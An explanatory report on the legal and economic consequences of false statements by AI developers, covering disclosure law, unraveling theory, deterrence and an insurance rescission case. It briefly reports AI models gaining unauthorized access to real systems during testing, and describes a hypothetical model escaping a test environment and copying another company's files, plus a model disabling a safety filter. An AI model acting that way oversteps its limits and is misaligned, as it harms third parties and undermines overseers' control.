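# Legal Consequences for False Statements by AI Developers About Training, Capabilities and Safety

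## What AI developers report, to whom, and how the law can punish a false report

AI developers make statements about what data they used to train a model, what it can do, how well its safeguards work and what has gone wrong in use. They publish some of these statements in a system card, the technical document released with a new model. They make others to regulators and outside evaluators, or in contracts and stock-market filings. A false statement in any of these settings can have legal consequences, from the loss of a contract to a criminal conviction. Most of the applicable law is much older than AI and comes from contract, insurance, consumer protection and securities regulation, but a few recent statutes deal specifically with AI developers.

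Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what it reports, because the developer keeps the training logs, the raw evaluation results and the incident records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards at the time. The company assured Greg Casar, a member of Congress, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behavior. The assurance may well be correct, but Casar (2026) answered in a letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate it while the company withheld the logs.

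A developer can also be wrong about its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to produce training feedback. The same setting also turned off logging. Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the filters were still off, without considering those platforms. It rated the risk from its models as "very low" then, but now rates the risk they posed in February as "low". Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse.

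### Who receives the reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires reports from frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these companies must publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The European Union's requirements include a public summary of training data.

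Outside evaluators see more than the public does, on terms they negotiate with the developer. METR, an organization that tests models and reviews companies' risk claims, has worked under several such arrangements with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November METR had much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help competing developers.

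An earlier pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could withdraw without public notice. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it needed good working relationships with the companies and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An outside review therefore does not remove the need to rely on the developer's honesty, a problem that also arose with Volkswagen's emissions tests.

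Customers read system cards to decide whether a product is fit for their purpose. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its email, for instance, has to worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message that the agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate against indirect attacks of this kind, up from 96.23%. A customer's legal position depends heavily on whether it relies on that figure informally or asks for it in the contract.

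An insurer gets its information mainly from the application for cover, which is ordinarily private. An underwriter would probably want facts like those OpenAI gave about internal use of GPT-6 Astra: the company encrypts the model's saved versions, and its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a workload. Investors can read the registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic had filed one by late October 2026.

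AI developers publish system cards and public versions of their risk reports. Customers, investors and regulators can all read these documents, so a single wrong sentence may mislead all three groups, and each has different rights.

### What the reports cover

Reports on training data tend to be general. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU template, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. These are the top ranges on the form. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the websites it crawled by category, such as "legal and government resources". Very little of this is precise enough to be false. Some answers are precise enough, such as the "no" OpenAI ticked when asked whether it had trained the model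 on users' interactions with that model, and the "yes" it ticked for interactions with its other products. The summary has no figure for computing power. SB 53 applies only above a computing threshold, so a developer that understated its figure could appear to fall outside the law.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer may be tempted to overstate a capability to its customers and understate it to a regulator. Claims about safeguards are usually reassuring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as they flagged the previous model.

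How complete an incident report is depends on how thoroughly the developer searched for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the earliest had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Casar wanted to know which models and what period the review covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

Outsiders know less about internal use than about anything else developers report, because a company can use a model for months without releasing it. Anthropic's August report covered one such system, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than anything the company had released. According to The Next Web, the company also estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The evaluators who saw the private version of the report agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR's *Review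 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 calls for quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use but does not specify which facts about that use to disclose. They suggest concrete questions, such as what share of the changes to a training pipeline a human expert reviews and how long models run without human steering. A wrong answer to such a question would be much easier to identify than a wrong general assurance.

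### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose that a company, Larch AI, publishes a short model card for its new model, Heron. The card contains three statements about safety and nothing about incidents:

- In our tests, Heron refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons.
- An outside laboratory attacked Heron's safeguards for two weeks and did not get past them.
- We will repeat these tests before we release any later version.

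Larch's own records show a refusal rate of 91%, so the first line is a false statement. An outsider would need the test prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model to discover this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the materials that developers typically withhold. Developers can also publish false figures by mistake. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

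The line about the laboratory is accurate word for word, but the laboratory attacked a version with an extra filter that Larch removed before the release. The line is therefore a half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads by omission. Half-truths are harder to spot than false figures, and careful companies produce them too. Anthropic had one of its models compare a draft of the August risk report with internal records, then published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The company called the criticism fair, according to The Next Web.

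In March, Heron broke out of a test environment and copied files from another company's server. Larch's card omits the incident. American law generally punishes silence only when there is a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can support a private claim under the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a pure omission cannot. If Larch had listed two trivial incidents and left out the one in March, its card would have contained a half-truth. A statute can also create a duty to speak, as SB 53 does for critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, so Larch's legal position would depend partly on what happened to the server.

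In the autumn, Larch releases Heron 2 without repeating the tests. It has broken a promise, but the sentence on the card was not necessarily false when Larch wrote it. A promise in a contract binds the company whatever it intended. Outside a contract, the usual way to hold Larch liable is to show that it never meant to keep the promise and so misstated its intention when it made it. Similarly, a forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie if the speaker honestly believed it and had a reasonable basis for it.

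Broken promises matter here because developers' safety frameworks consist largely of statements about future conduct. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Breaches are often hard to establish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median company scored 18%. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions like pausing development. SB 53 allows fines for developers that violate their own frameworks, but the researchers consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

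### Terms that decide a case

A representation is a statement of fact that another party relies on when deciding whether to contract, invest, approve or insure. Larch's 98% figure is a representation, but "Heron is a wonderfully safe model" probably is not, because courts tend to treat vague praise as sales talk. A risk rating such as "low" falls between the two. It is a statement of opinion, but it can still mislead if the speaker does not believe it or conceals facts that undercut its basis.

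A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true. If Larch warrants the 98% figure in its contract with a hospital, the hospital has a remedy if the figure is wrong, even if everyone at Larch believed it.

A statement is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person who relies on it. The exact test differs by field. For investors, the Supreme Court asked in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. In insurance law, the test is commonly whether the insurer would have refused the cover or charged more for it. Many errors are too minor to meet any such test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records a June 2026 correction to the "effort level" at which a model had done best on one benchmark, an error that seems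 very unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

Reliance means that the person acted because of the statement. A customer who never saw Larch's card or heard the figure from anyone else did not rely on it. Government agencies can usually enforce a statute without showing that any particular person relied on the statement.

Fraud claims require scienter, a guilty state of mind that means an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness. Suppose an engineer at Larch accidentally typed 98 instead of 91. That is a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. If a manager saw the 91 and changed it to 98, the manager intended to deceive. If two engineers warned that the scoring script was broken and the manager published its output without investigating the warning, a court could find recklessness. The published figure is the same in all three situations, and the evidence that distinguishes them is in Larch's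 internal messages.

### The legal consequences

The table gives the position in the United States in outline. Details vary between states and statutes.

| Consequence | Who can start it | What they must prove | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission: the undoing of a contract from its start because a misrepresentation obtained it | The other party to the contract, such as an insurer or customer | A false representation, usually a material one, that led them to agree; an innocent error can be enough | The contract and its benefits; each side normally returns what it received |
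| Warranty damages | The party that received the warranty | The warranted fact was untrue and this caused a loss; no scienter, though some states require reliance | Money, often the gap between the value promised and the value delivered |
| Civil penalty: money paid to the state for breaking a rule | An attorney general or agency | A breach of the rule; no loss, and scienter only where the statute asks for it | A payment to the state, up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
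| Investor suit for fraud | People who bought or sold the company's securities | A material misstatement or half-truth, scienter, reliance and a resulting loss | Damages or a settlement, plus legal costs |
| Injunction: a court order to do or stop doing something | An agency, or a private party with a right to sue | Typically a violation that is likely to continue or recur; private parties must usually show harm that money cannot repair | Freedom to continue the conduct; disobeying the order is contempt of court |
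| Criminal charges | Public prosecutors | Every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt; for fraud, an intent to defraud | Fines and, for individuals, possibly prison |

Civil penalties are available only under particular rules, and California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is one of the few aimed at frontier developers. Investors do not always have to prove scienter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement once that statement takes effect, even if the error was innocent, and buyers generally need not show reliance. An AI company that goes public therefore faces stricter liability for a sentence in its registration statement than for the same sentence in a system card.

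## When honesty pays: the economics of disclosure and a laboratory test

A seller with a good product usually wants buyers to know how good it is. Economists have worked out when this motive is enough for buyers to learn the truth, and when the law has to help. Most of the theory dates from the early 1980s and concerns ordinary sellers, but it applies to anyone who knows more than their audience, including an AI developer that has tested its own model.

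### Why buyers can treat silence as bad news

Suppose many firms sell a product whose quality varies evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, but buyers know only the range, and they pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If buyers start by assuming that a silent firm is average, they offer 50 for its product. Every firm above 50 then does better by disclosing. Only the firms between 0 and 50 stay silent, and their average is 25. Once buyers realize this, they offer 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. The next offer is 12.5. The nth offer is 100/2ⁿ, so by the tenth it is below 0.1, and in the end only the worst firm has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unraveling.

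A buyer can work through all of these rounds mentally before anyone trades, or find the end point with a little algebra. If every firm below some quality t stays silent, silent firms receive a price equal to their average quality, t/2. A firm with quality exactly t could get t by disclosing, so it is indifferent only if t equals t/2, which means t is zero.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved more general versions of this result. Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Vague claims therefore unravel too. If Larch AI, the invented company from the previous section, stated that its Heron model refused "at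 least 90%" of dangerous requests, a careful customer would assume 90%, so Larch would do better to publish the 91% figure from its records.

Milgrom's proof relies on averages. A firm of quality q can always prove its quality and receive a price of q, so it will never accept less. Buyers with correct expectations do not overpay on average, so the average price must equal the average quality, which is 50 here. If some firms received more than their quality, others would have to receive less, and those firms would disclose. Every firm therefore receives what its product is worth and gains nothing by hiding its quality.

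Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. The customers only need to understand the seller's motives. This makes the theory relevant to new products, which often have a single supplier at first.

Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure adds no information. He thought broad duties to disclose could do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would bury the important facts among irrelevant ones. But he urged "extreme caution" about his conclusion, since it fails when disclosure is costly. He also saw a possible use for disclosure duties where buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many hidden defects a house may have. Buyers of AI systems often don't know what to ask either.

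### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that disclosures cannot be false. Grossman meant facts that anyone can check easily after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Milgrom suggested that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could keep sellers truthful. A refusal rate is precise enough to check, but outsiders usually lack the materials to check it.

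Milgrom's version also assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back, so that in effect they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." This is a demanding assumption for AI incidents. Casar asked Anthropic for this kind of statement when he wanted it to rule out any other incidents.

Everyone must also agree on what counts as good news. Grossman ranks products by what buyers would pay for them, which gives a single order from worst to best. AI models have no such order when it comes to finding software flaws, because a security company may want more of this ability and a regulator less. If the developer publishes nothing about it, the security company may suspect that the model is weak while the regulator suspects that it is dangerous. The simple theory does not predict what the developer will do in that case.

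Finally, buyers must actually draw the inference. They have to notice that something is missing, ask why, and lower their offer.

### Costs, missing information and crowded reports

Even when disclosure takes no effort, it can cost a company money by helping competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's November assessment. In a 1983 model of such costs by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, a manager discloses news only if it is good enough. According to the summary in Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), the higher the cost of disclosure, the better the news must be for the manager to disclose it.

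Suppose quality varies evenly from 0 to 100. Let c be the cost of disclosure and t the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. That firm gets t − c if it discloses and the average of the silent firms, t/2, if it doesn't. Setting t − c = t/2 puts the line at t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, for example, the line is at 20. A firm of quality 20 gets 10 either way. A firm of quality 30 discloses, because it then keeps 20 instead of getting 10. A firm of quality 15 would keep only 5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and gets 10. One firm in five is silent, and buyers no longer know whether a particular silent firm is worth 19 or nothing. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses except perhaps a firm of perfect quality.

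Some respectable firms also stay silent in this model, so outsiders judge the worst firms less harshly for their silence. A developer that withholds its evaluation methods to protect trade secrets may unintentionally help another that withholds them because its tests were poor. Zhu suggests in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that information may become less commercially sensitive over time, which lowers the cost of disclosure and therefore the threshold for it, and could explain why some firms report late. A developer that refuses to describe a training method in March may have little reason to refuse a year later.

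Obstacles other than cost can also prevent disclosure. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent, and investors cannot tell whether the manager is withholding a forecast or doesn't have one.

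Suppose that 100 firms could have tested their products but 25 never did, and buyers cannot tell which ones. The 25 untested firms are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and their average quality is 50. Of the 75 tested firms, the 25 with results below 33⅓ also stay silent, and their average quality is 16⅔. The average over all 50 silent firms is therefore 33⅓. Unraveling stops at that level because a tested firm just below it does slightly better by staying silent, while one just above it does better by disclosing.

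In general, if a fraction u of firms is uninformed, the line is at 100 × √u/(1 + √u). Even when only 1% of firms are uninformed, the line is at about 9, so roughly 9% of the informed firms can hide.

When an AI developer says it did not test for something, outsiders cannot tell whether it did test and disliked the result. The innocent explanation is sometimes true, as it was for the logs missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms. But a developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test, since it can then truthfully say that it knows of no problem. A rule that requires developers to run a named test and report that they ran it removes this excuse, while a rule that only requires them to disclose known risks does not.

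Milgrom also considered buyers with limited time. Suppose a seller has 20 test results and a buyer can take in only three. In the outcome Milgrom describes, the seller reports the three best, and the buyer assumes that the other 17 are no better than the worst of those three. Even this skeptical buyer does not learn whether the other results are slightly worse or terrible. A customer who reads only the summary of a long system card has much the same problem, even if the full results are in an appendix.

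### A test with real people

Unraveling depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether they are. A sender had information that a receiver lacked and chose whether to disclose it. The receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, which helped explain their behavior.

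Senders disclosed favorable information but withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Their actions closely followed their stated beliefs, so they erred at least partly because they expected the hidden information to be better than it was.

The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Hiding bad news was therefore often a sensible response to the receivers they faced, not a result of confusion or embarrassment.

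Suppose, for example, that a sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If receivers are fully suspicious, every sender except one with a 1 has a reason to disclose. If receivers instead guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding their number. Those numbers average 1.5, so receivers overestimate silent senders by one point on average. If receivers never learn the hidden numbers, they get no feedback that would correct their guess.

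How far this applies to AI depends on the reader. A hospital that buys one AI system may never find out what the system card left out, so it gets almost no feedback. An insurer that handles many claims can compare each application with what later went wrong, and an evaluator with access to internal records can compare them with the public version. Insurers and evaluators like these have a better chance of learning to distrust omissions, although the experiment did not test professional underwriters or safety evaluators, who may be more suspicious to begin with.

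The experiment also weakens Grossman's case against disclosure duties. He argued that buyers already infer from a seller's silence everything a duty would make the seller disclose. If many buyers don't make that inference, a duty gives them information they would not otherwise have, even where disclosure is free and lying is impossible.

### When a firm can lie

If nobody checks claims or punishes false ones, a firm of quality 10 can claim a quality of 100 as easily as a firm that has it. Sensible buyers then ignore all claims and pay every firm the same price. Good firms get less than their products are worth and may stop selling them.

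Punishment can restore the value of a claim. Let G be what a firm gains from a lie, p the probability that someone proves the lie and the firm pays for it, and F everything the firm then loses, including fines, damages and lost business. A firm that cares only about its expected profit tells the truth if pF is greater than G.

The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that catching every offender is too expensive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) restate his reasoning in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If the state catches fewer offenders and raises the penalty in proportion, the deterrent stays the same while enforcement costs less. By this logic, the penalty should be as high as possible.

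Suppose that Larch expects to earn an extra $4 million by publishing a refusal rate of 98% instead of the true 91%, and puts the chance that anyone will prove the lie at 10%. To make lying unprofitable, the loss F must then exceed $40 million. If F is $30 million, the expected loss is only $3 million, and Larch comes out $1 million ahead on average by lying. If an independent laboratory could raise the chance of proof to 20%, the same $30 million would be enough to deter the lie, because the expected loss would be $6 million.

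A company cannot lose more than it has. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty in their model and suggest that the cap may be the offender's wealth. If Larch has only $25 million, a fine of $60 million deters it no more than a fine of $25 million. With a 10% probability of being fined, its expected loss is $2.5 million, so it still gains from the lie. Only a probability above 16% would deter it. If the owners take money out of the company until $10 million is left, the probability has to exceed 40%. A small developer may be hard to deter with money alone, however large the penalty in the statute. A large developer has more to lose, but also more to gain from a lie about a product that brings in billions.

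Prison can add to deterrence when a defendant can't afford a larger fine. Kaplow and Shavell treat it as a supplement to fines because it uses up society's resources, while a fine only transfers money. Prison also applies to individuals, whose incentives can differ from the company's. A manager who expects a bonus now and a different job in two years may care little about a fine the company might pay in five.

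A legal maximum on penalties can have the same effect as limited assets. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not by itself deter a single lie worth $4 million, even if discovery were certain, though lost contracts and damage to the developer's reputation might make up the difference. A fixed penalty also deters small lies better than large ones, unless large ones are much easier to detect. If each percentage point added to a reported refusal rate is worth $500,000 and the expected penalty is $3 million, a developer can expect to lose money by exaggerating the rate by two points but to profit by exaggerating it by ten.

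Courts and regulators weaken deterrence both when they clear liars and when they condemn honest developers. Suppose that a regulator examines 20% of developers and imposes a loss of $30 million on those it finds to have lied. If its examinations are perfect, a liar expects to lose $6 million and an honest developer nothing. Now suppose that examiners clear a fifth of the liars and wrongly condemn a tenth of the honest developers. Liars then expect to lose $4.8 million and honest developers $600,000. The decision to lie depends on the difference, which has fallen from $6 million to $4.2 million. Larch would still tell the truth, but by a narrow margin. Kaplow and Shavell derive the general formula. The errors may be considerable in fraud cases, because a court has to decide what people knew when they published a number.

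Unraveling and punishment therefore require different kinds of checking. Unraveling in its original form requires that the recipient can verify each disclosure or that something else guarantees its truth. Punishment can work even if the customer cannot check anything, as long as a regulator, an employee or an opposing party in a lawsuit has a sufficient chance of proving the truth later. If that chance, p, is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter a false statement. Economists have tried to measure p for corporate fraud, and technical checks on claims about training could raise it for AI developers.

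If the expected penalty is greater than the gain from any lie, disclosures become credible and unraveling can start again. But a penalty for lying doesn't stop a developer with a poor result from staying silent and hoping that its readers resemble the receivers in the experiment. To change that, the law has to punish silence, or readers have to become more suspicious of it.

### Why a warranty can stand in for information

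Sometimes a seller cannot prove its product's quality at a reasonable cost, but everyone can see when the product fails, as when a car breaks down. Grossman argued that a warranty can then replace the missing disclosure, because a promise to pay for failures costs a seller more if its product fails more often.

Suppose an AI system is worth $100,000 a year to a customer if it works and $40,000 if it fails. Under a full warranty, the developer pays the customer $60,000 after a failure. The customer ends up with $100,000 either way, and so will pay up to that much for the system without knowing how reliable the developer is. At that price, a reliable developer, whose system fails 5% of the time, expects to pay out $3,000 and keep $97,000. A developer whose system fails 30% of the time expects to pay out $18,000 and keep $82,000.

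The unreliable developer could try to avoid this cost by offering a partial warranty that pays only $20,000 and charging slightly less than $98,000, a fair price if the system were reliable. It would expect to pay out $6,000 and keep almost $92,000, nearly $10,000 more than before. The reliable developer has no reason to make this offer, because it would expect to pay out $1,000 and keep a little less than the $97,000 it already gets. A customer who sees the offer can therefore work out that it comes from the unreliable developer and refuse to pay that price.

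In Grossman's model every seller therefore ends up offering a full warranty, and buyers take anything less as bad news, just as they do silence. He contrasts this with a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which many sellers compete, customers differ in their dislike of risk, and better firms offer larger warranties, so customers can judge a product's quality by the size of its warranty. In Grossman's model, the warranty protects customers so fully that they no longer need to know the quality. Both models depend on the same warranty costing a good seller less than a bad one.

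A warranty of this kind requires a failure that a third party can recognize, a court that will enforce the promise and a seller that can pay. Nobody has to verify the developer's tests, training data or intentions. A promise that an AI system will be available 99.9% of the time meets these conditions, and perhaps so does a promise that it will not send customer records to outsiders. A warranty against catastrophe does not, because the losses would exceed any developer's assets and the contract would be worth little afterwards.

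Buyers can also affect the risk. If the developer covers all of a hospital's losses, the hospital might save money by switching off a filter or skipping human review, and the developer would then pay for the hospital's carelessness. Grossman's basic model excludes this problem, though he thought his result could survive some forms of it. He was surprised that sellers do not offer more warranties, and doubted that careless buyers fully explained this, since insurers cover many of the same risks. He noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. An outside insurer can pay for a loss just as well, but the buyer can learn about the alarm from the policy only if its terms depend on which alarm the buyer chose.

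### Why a confession should cost less

The law can also use what a firm knows about its own violations. Kaplow and Shavell start from the usual situation, in which an authority examines some firms at random and punishes the violators it finds. They then let violators report themselves and pay a smaller penalty with certainty. If s is the full penalty and p is the chance of an examination, a violator will report as long as the reduced penalty is no more than ps.

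If the regulator in the earlier example, which examines 20% of developers and imposes $30 million on violators, now has perfect examinations, a violator that keeps quiet expects to lose $6 million. It will report itself if doing so costs just under $6 million. The penalty therefore has to be reduced by s(1 − p), or $24 million, which is 80% of the full amount. Even with this large a reduction, deterrence is practically unchanged, because a developer deciding whether to break the rule still expects the violation to cost about $6 million.

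Suppose ten out of 100 developers have broken the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator examines 20 developers and on average catches two of the ten, for a total of $60 million in penalties. With self-reporting, all ten come forward and pay about the same total. The regulator then examines 20% of the other 90, or 18 developers instead of 20, which saves a little money. It also learns about ten violations instead of two. For AI safety, the extra information would probably be worth much more than the savings.

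Smaller reductions do not work. If the regulator offers a discount of one third, a developer that reports itself pays $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million, so it stays quiet. Kaplow and Shavell believe this mistake is common, with reductions often modest even when punishment is far from certain. The right discount also depends on the evidence the authority already has. A developer should get a large reduction for reporting an incident before anyone suspects it, but very little for reporting it the day after an employee has given the logs to a prosecutor.

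A complete amnesty would be too generous, because developers could break the rule, report it and pay nothing. Firms that do not report must also still face a real threat of a penalty. If the regulator stops examining them because so many others are confessing, p falls toward zero and firms stop confessing.

Some firms do not report because they do not know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell mention a company that does not know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer may likewise have to search hard for its own incidents, as Anthropic did. A reduced penalty of exactly ps gives a developer no financial reason to search, because it expects to lose the same amount whether it searches and reports or remains ignorant. The regulator would have to require the search or offer a somewhat larger discount, which would weaken deterrence to some extent.

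Early reports can also limit harm, which Kaplow and Shavell illustrate with a toxic spill. Larch's Heron copied files from another company's server. If Larch had told that company, the company could have changed its passwords and looked for further damage the same day.

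## Losing insurance cover: Travelers v. International Control Services

An insurer that finds a false answer in an application can often undo the policy and refuse to pay, without any regulator having to act. The policyholder then loses its cover just when it needs it. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers used this remedy against a manufacturer that had given wrong answers about a technical safeguard.

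### The application and the attack

International Control Services (ICS), of Decatur, Illinois, makes electronics for other companies and had about 150 employees. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. ICS told Travelers about the attack when it applied for cyber insurance and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

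Travelers asked ICS about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. An analysis by the law firm Taft, *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, quotes two of the questions. On the application form, Travelers asked whether ICS required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". On a separate attestation, it asked whether ICS required MFA for all internal and remote administrator access to its endpoints and servers. ICS answered yes to both. Its president, Dennis Espinoza, signed the two documents in March 2022, and a $1 million policy took effect on April 4.

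In May, ransomware attackers got into an ICS server. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used MFA only on its firewall. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Travelers alleged that ICS had also claimed to require MFA for email, remote access, servers, network infrastructure and directory services.

Travelers sued on July 6, asking a federal court to declare the policy void and rule that it owed ICS nothing for the May attack or any other claim. It argued that the false answers had materially affected its acceptance of the risk, and that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

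On August 26, Travelers and ICS jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", as Insurance Journal reported. They agreed that the policy would cover nobody for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own legal costs. The court entered the order on August 30, less than eight weeks after Travelers sued.

### What the agreement left undecided

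Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether the answers were false or material. Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers, Carriers and Policyholders* notes that the agreed text records only Travelers' assertion that it had relied on incorrect statements. The case is therefore evidence of what an insurer can achieve with such a suit, but it sets no precedent on the disputed points.

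Observers disagreed about who would have won. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter for healthcare organizations, said Travelers appeared to have a strong case. Taft was more doubtful, pointing out that the question on the application form never mentioned servers. The attestation did, but Taft argued that a security badge for the server room, combined with a password, is also a form of MFA. It added that an employee who had to use MFA to log on from outside had arguably used it for remote access to everything behind the firewall. These arguments might have helped ICS with remote access, but much less with internal access, which the attestation expressly covered, unless ICS controlled its server room with badges.

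Taft's better argument was that Espinoza's signature certified the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief. In *Golden Rule v. Schwartz* (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer that uses this wording must judge the answers by what the applicant actually knew and believed. But according to the same decision, as quoted in ALFA International's *All Bets Are Off*, a sincere belief does not save an applicant if the facts he knows clearly contradict it. The court gave the example of people who watched the Apollo landings and still believe that the moon is made of cheese.

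A trial would therefore have had to establish what Espinoza knew about his company's login settings. Bortnick and Meer observe that chief executives may not fully understand the technical questions they answer. An AI developer could have the same problem if a finance director signs the application and only the engineers know which filters are running. The director's ignorance could protect the developer if the signature is qualified by "knowledge and belief", but otherwise it may make no difference.

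### From a fort in Sumatra to the Illinois statute

The duty to tell an insurer the truth goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, a Court of King's Bench case about a fort. George Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough in Sumatra, took out insurance through his brother against the fort's capture by a foreign enemy between October 1759 and October 1760. The French captured it within that year. The underwriter, Charles Boehm, argued that Carter had concealed the fort's weakness and the likelihood of a French attack. Carter had written about both in letters, and even the broker who arranged the insurance did not believe Boehm would have taken the risk if he had seen them.

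Carter won anyway. His lawyers argued that every merchant in London knew the circumstances, and a jury of merchants found for him. Lord Mansfield, the judge, refused Boehm a new trial in 1766. But the principle he stated has mostly helped insurers since. As AILA's *French attack heralds hallmark of British law* recounts, he held that good faith forbids either side from concealing what it privately knows in order to draw the other into a bargain. Even an accidental omission could void the policy, because the insurer would be carrying a different risk from the one it had agreed to.

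Mansfield also limited the duty to disclose in *Carter v Boehm*, saying that applicants need not mention what the underwriter knows, ought to know or chooses not to hear about. Under such a rule, an AI developer would not have to tell its insurer that language models sometimes invent facts, but it would have to disclose an unpublished test in which its own model had disabled a safety filter.

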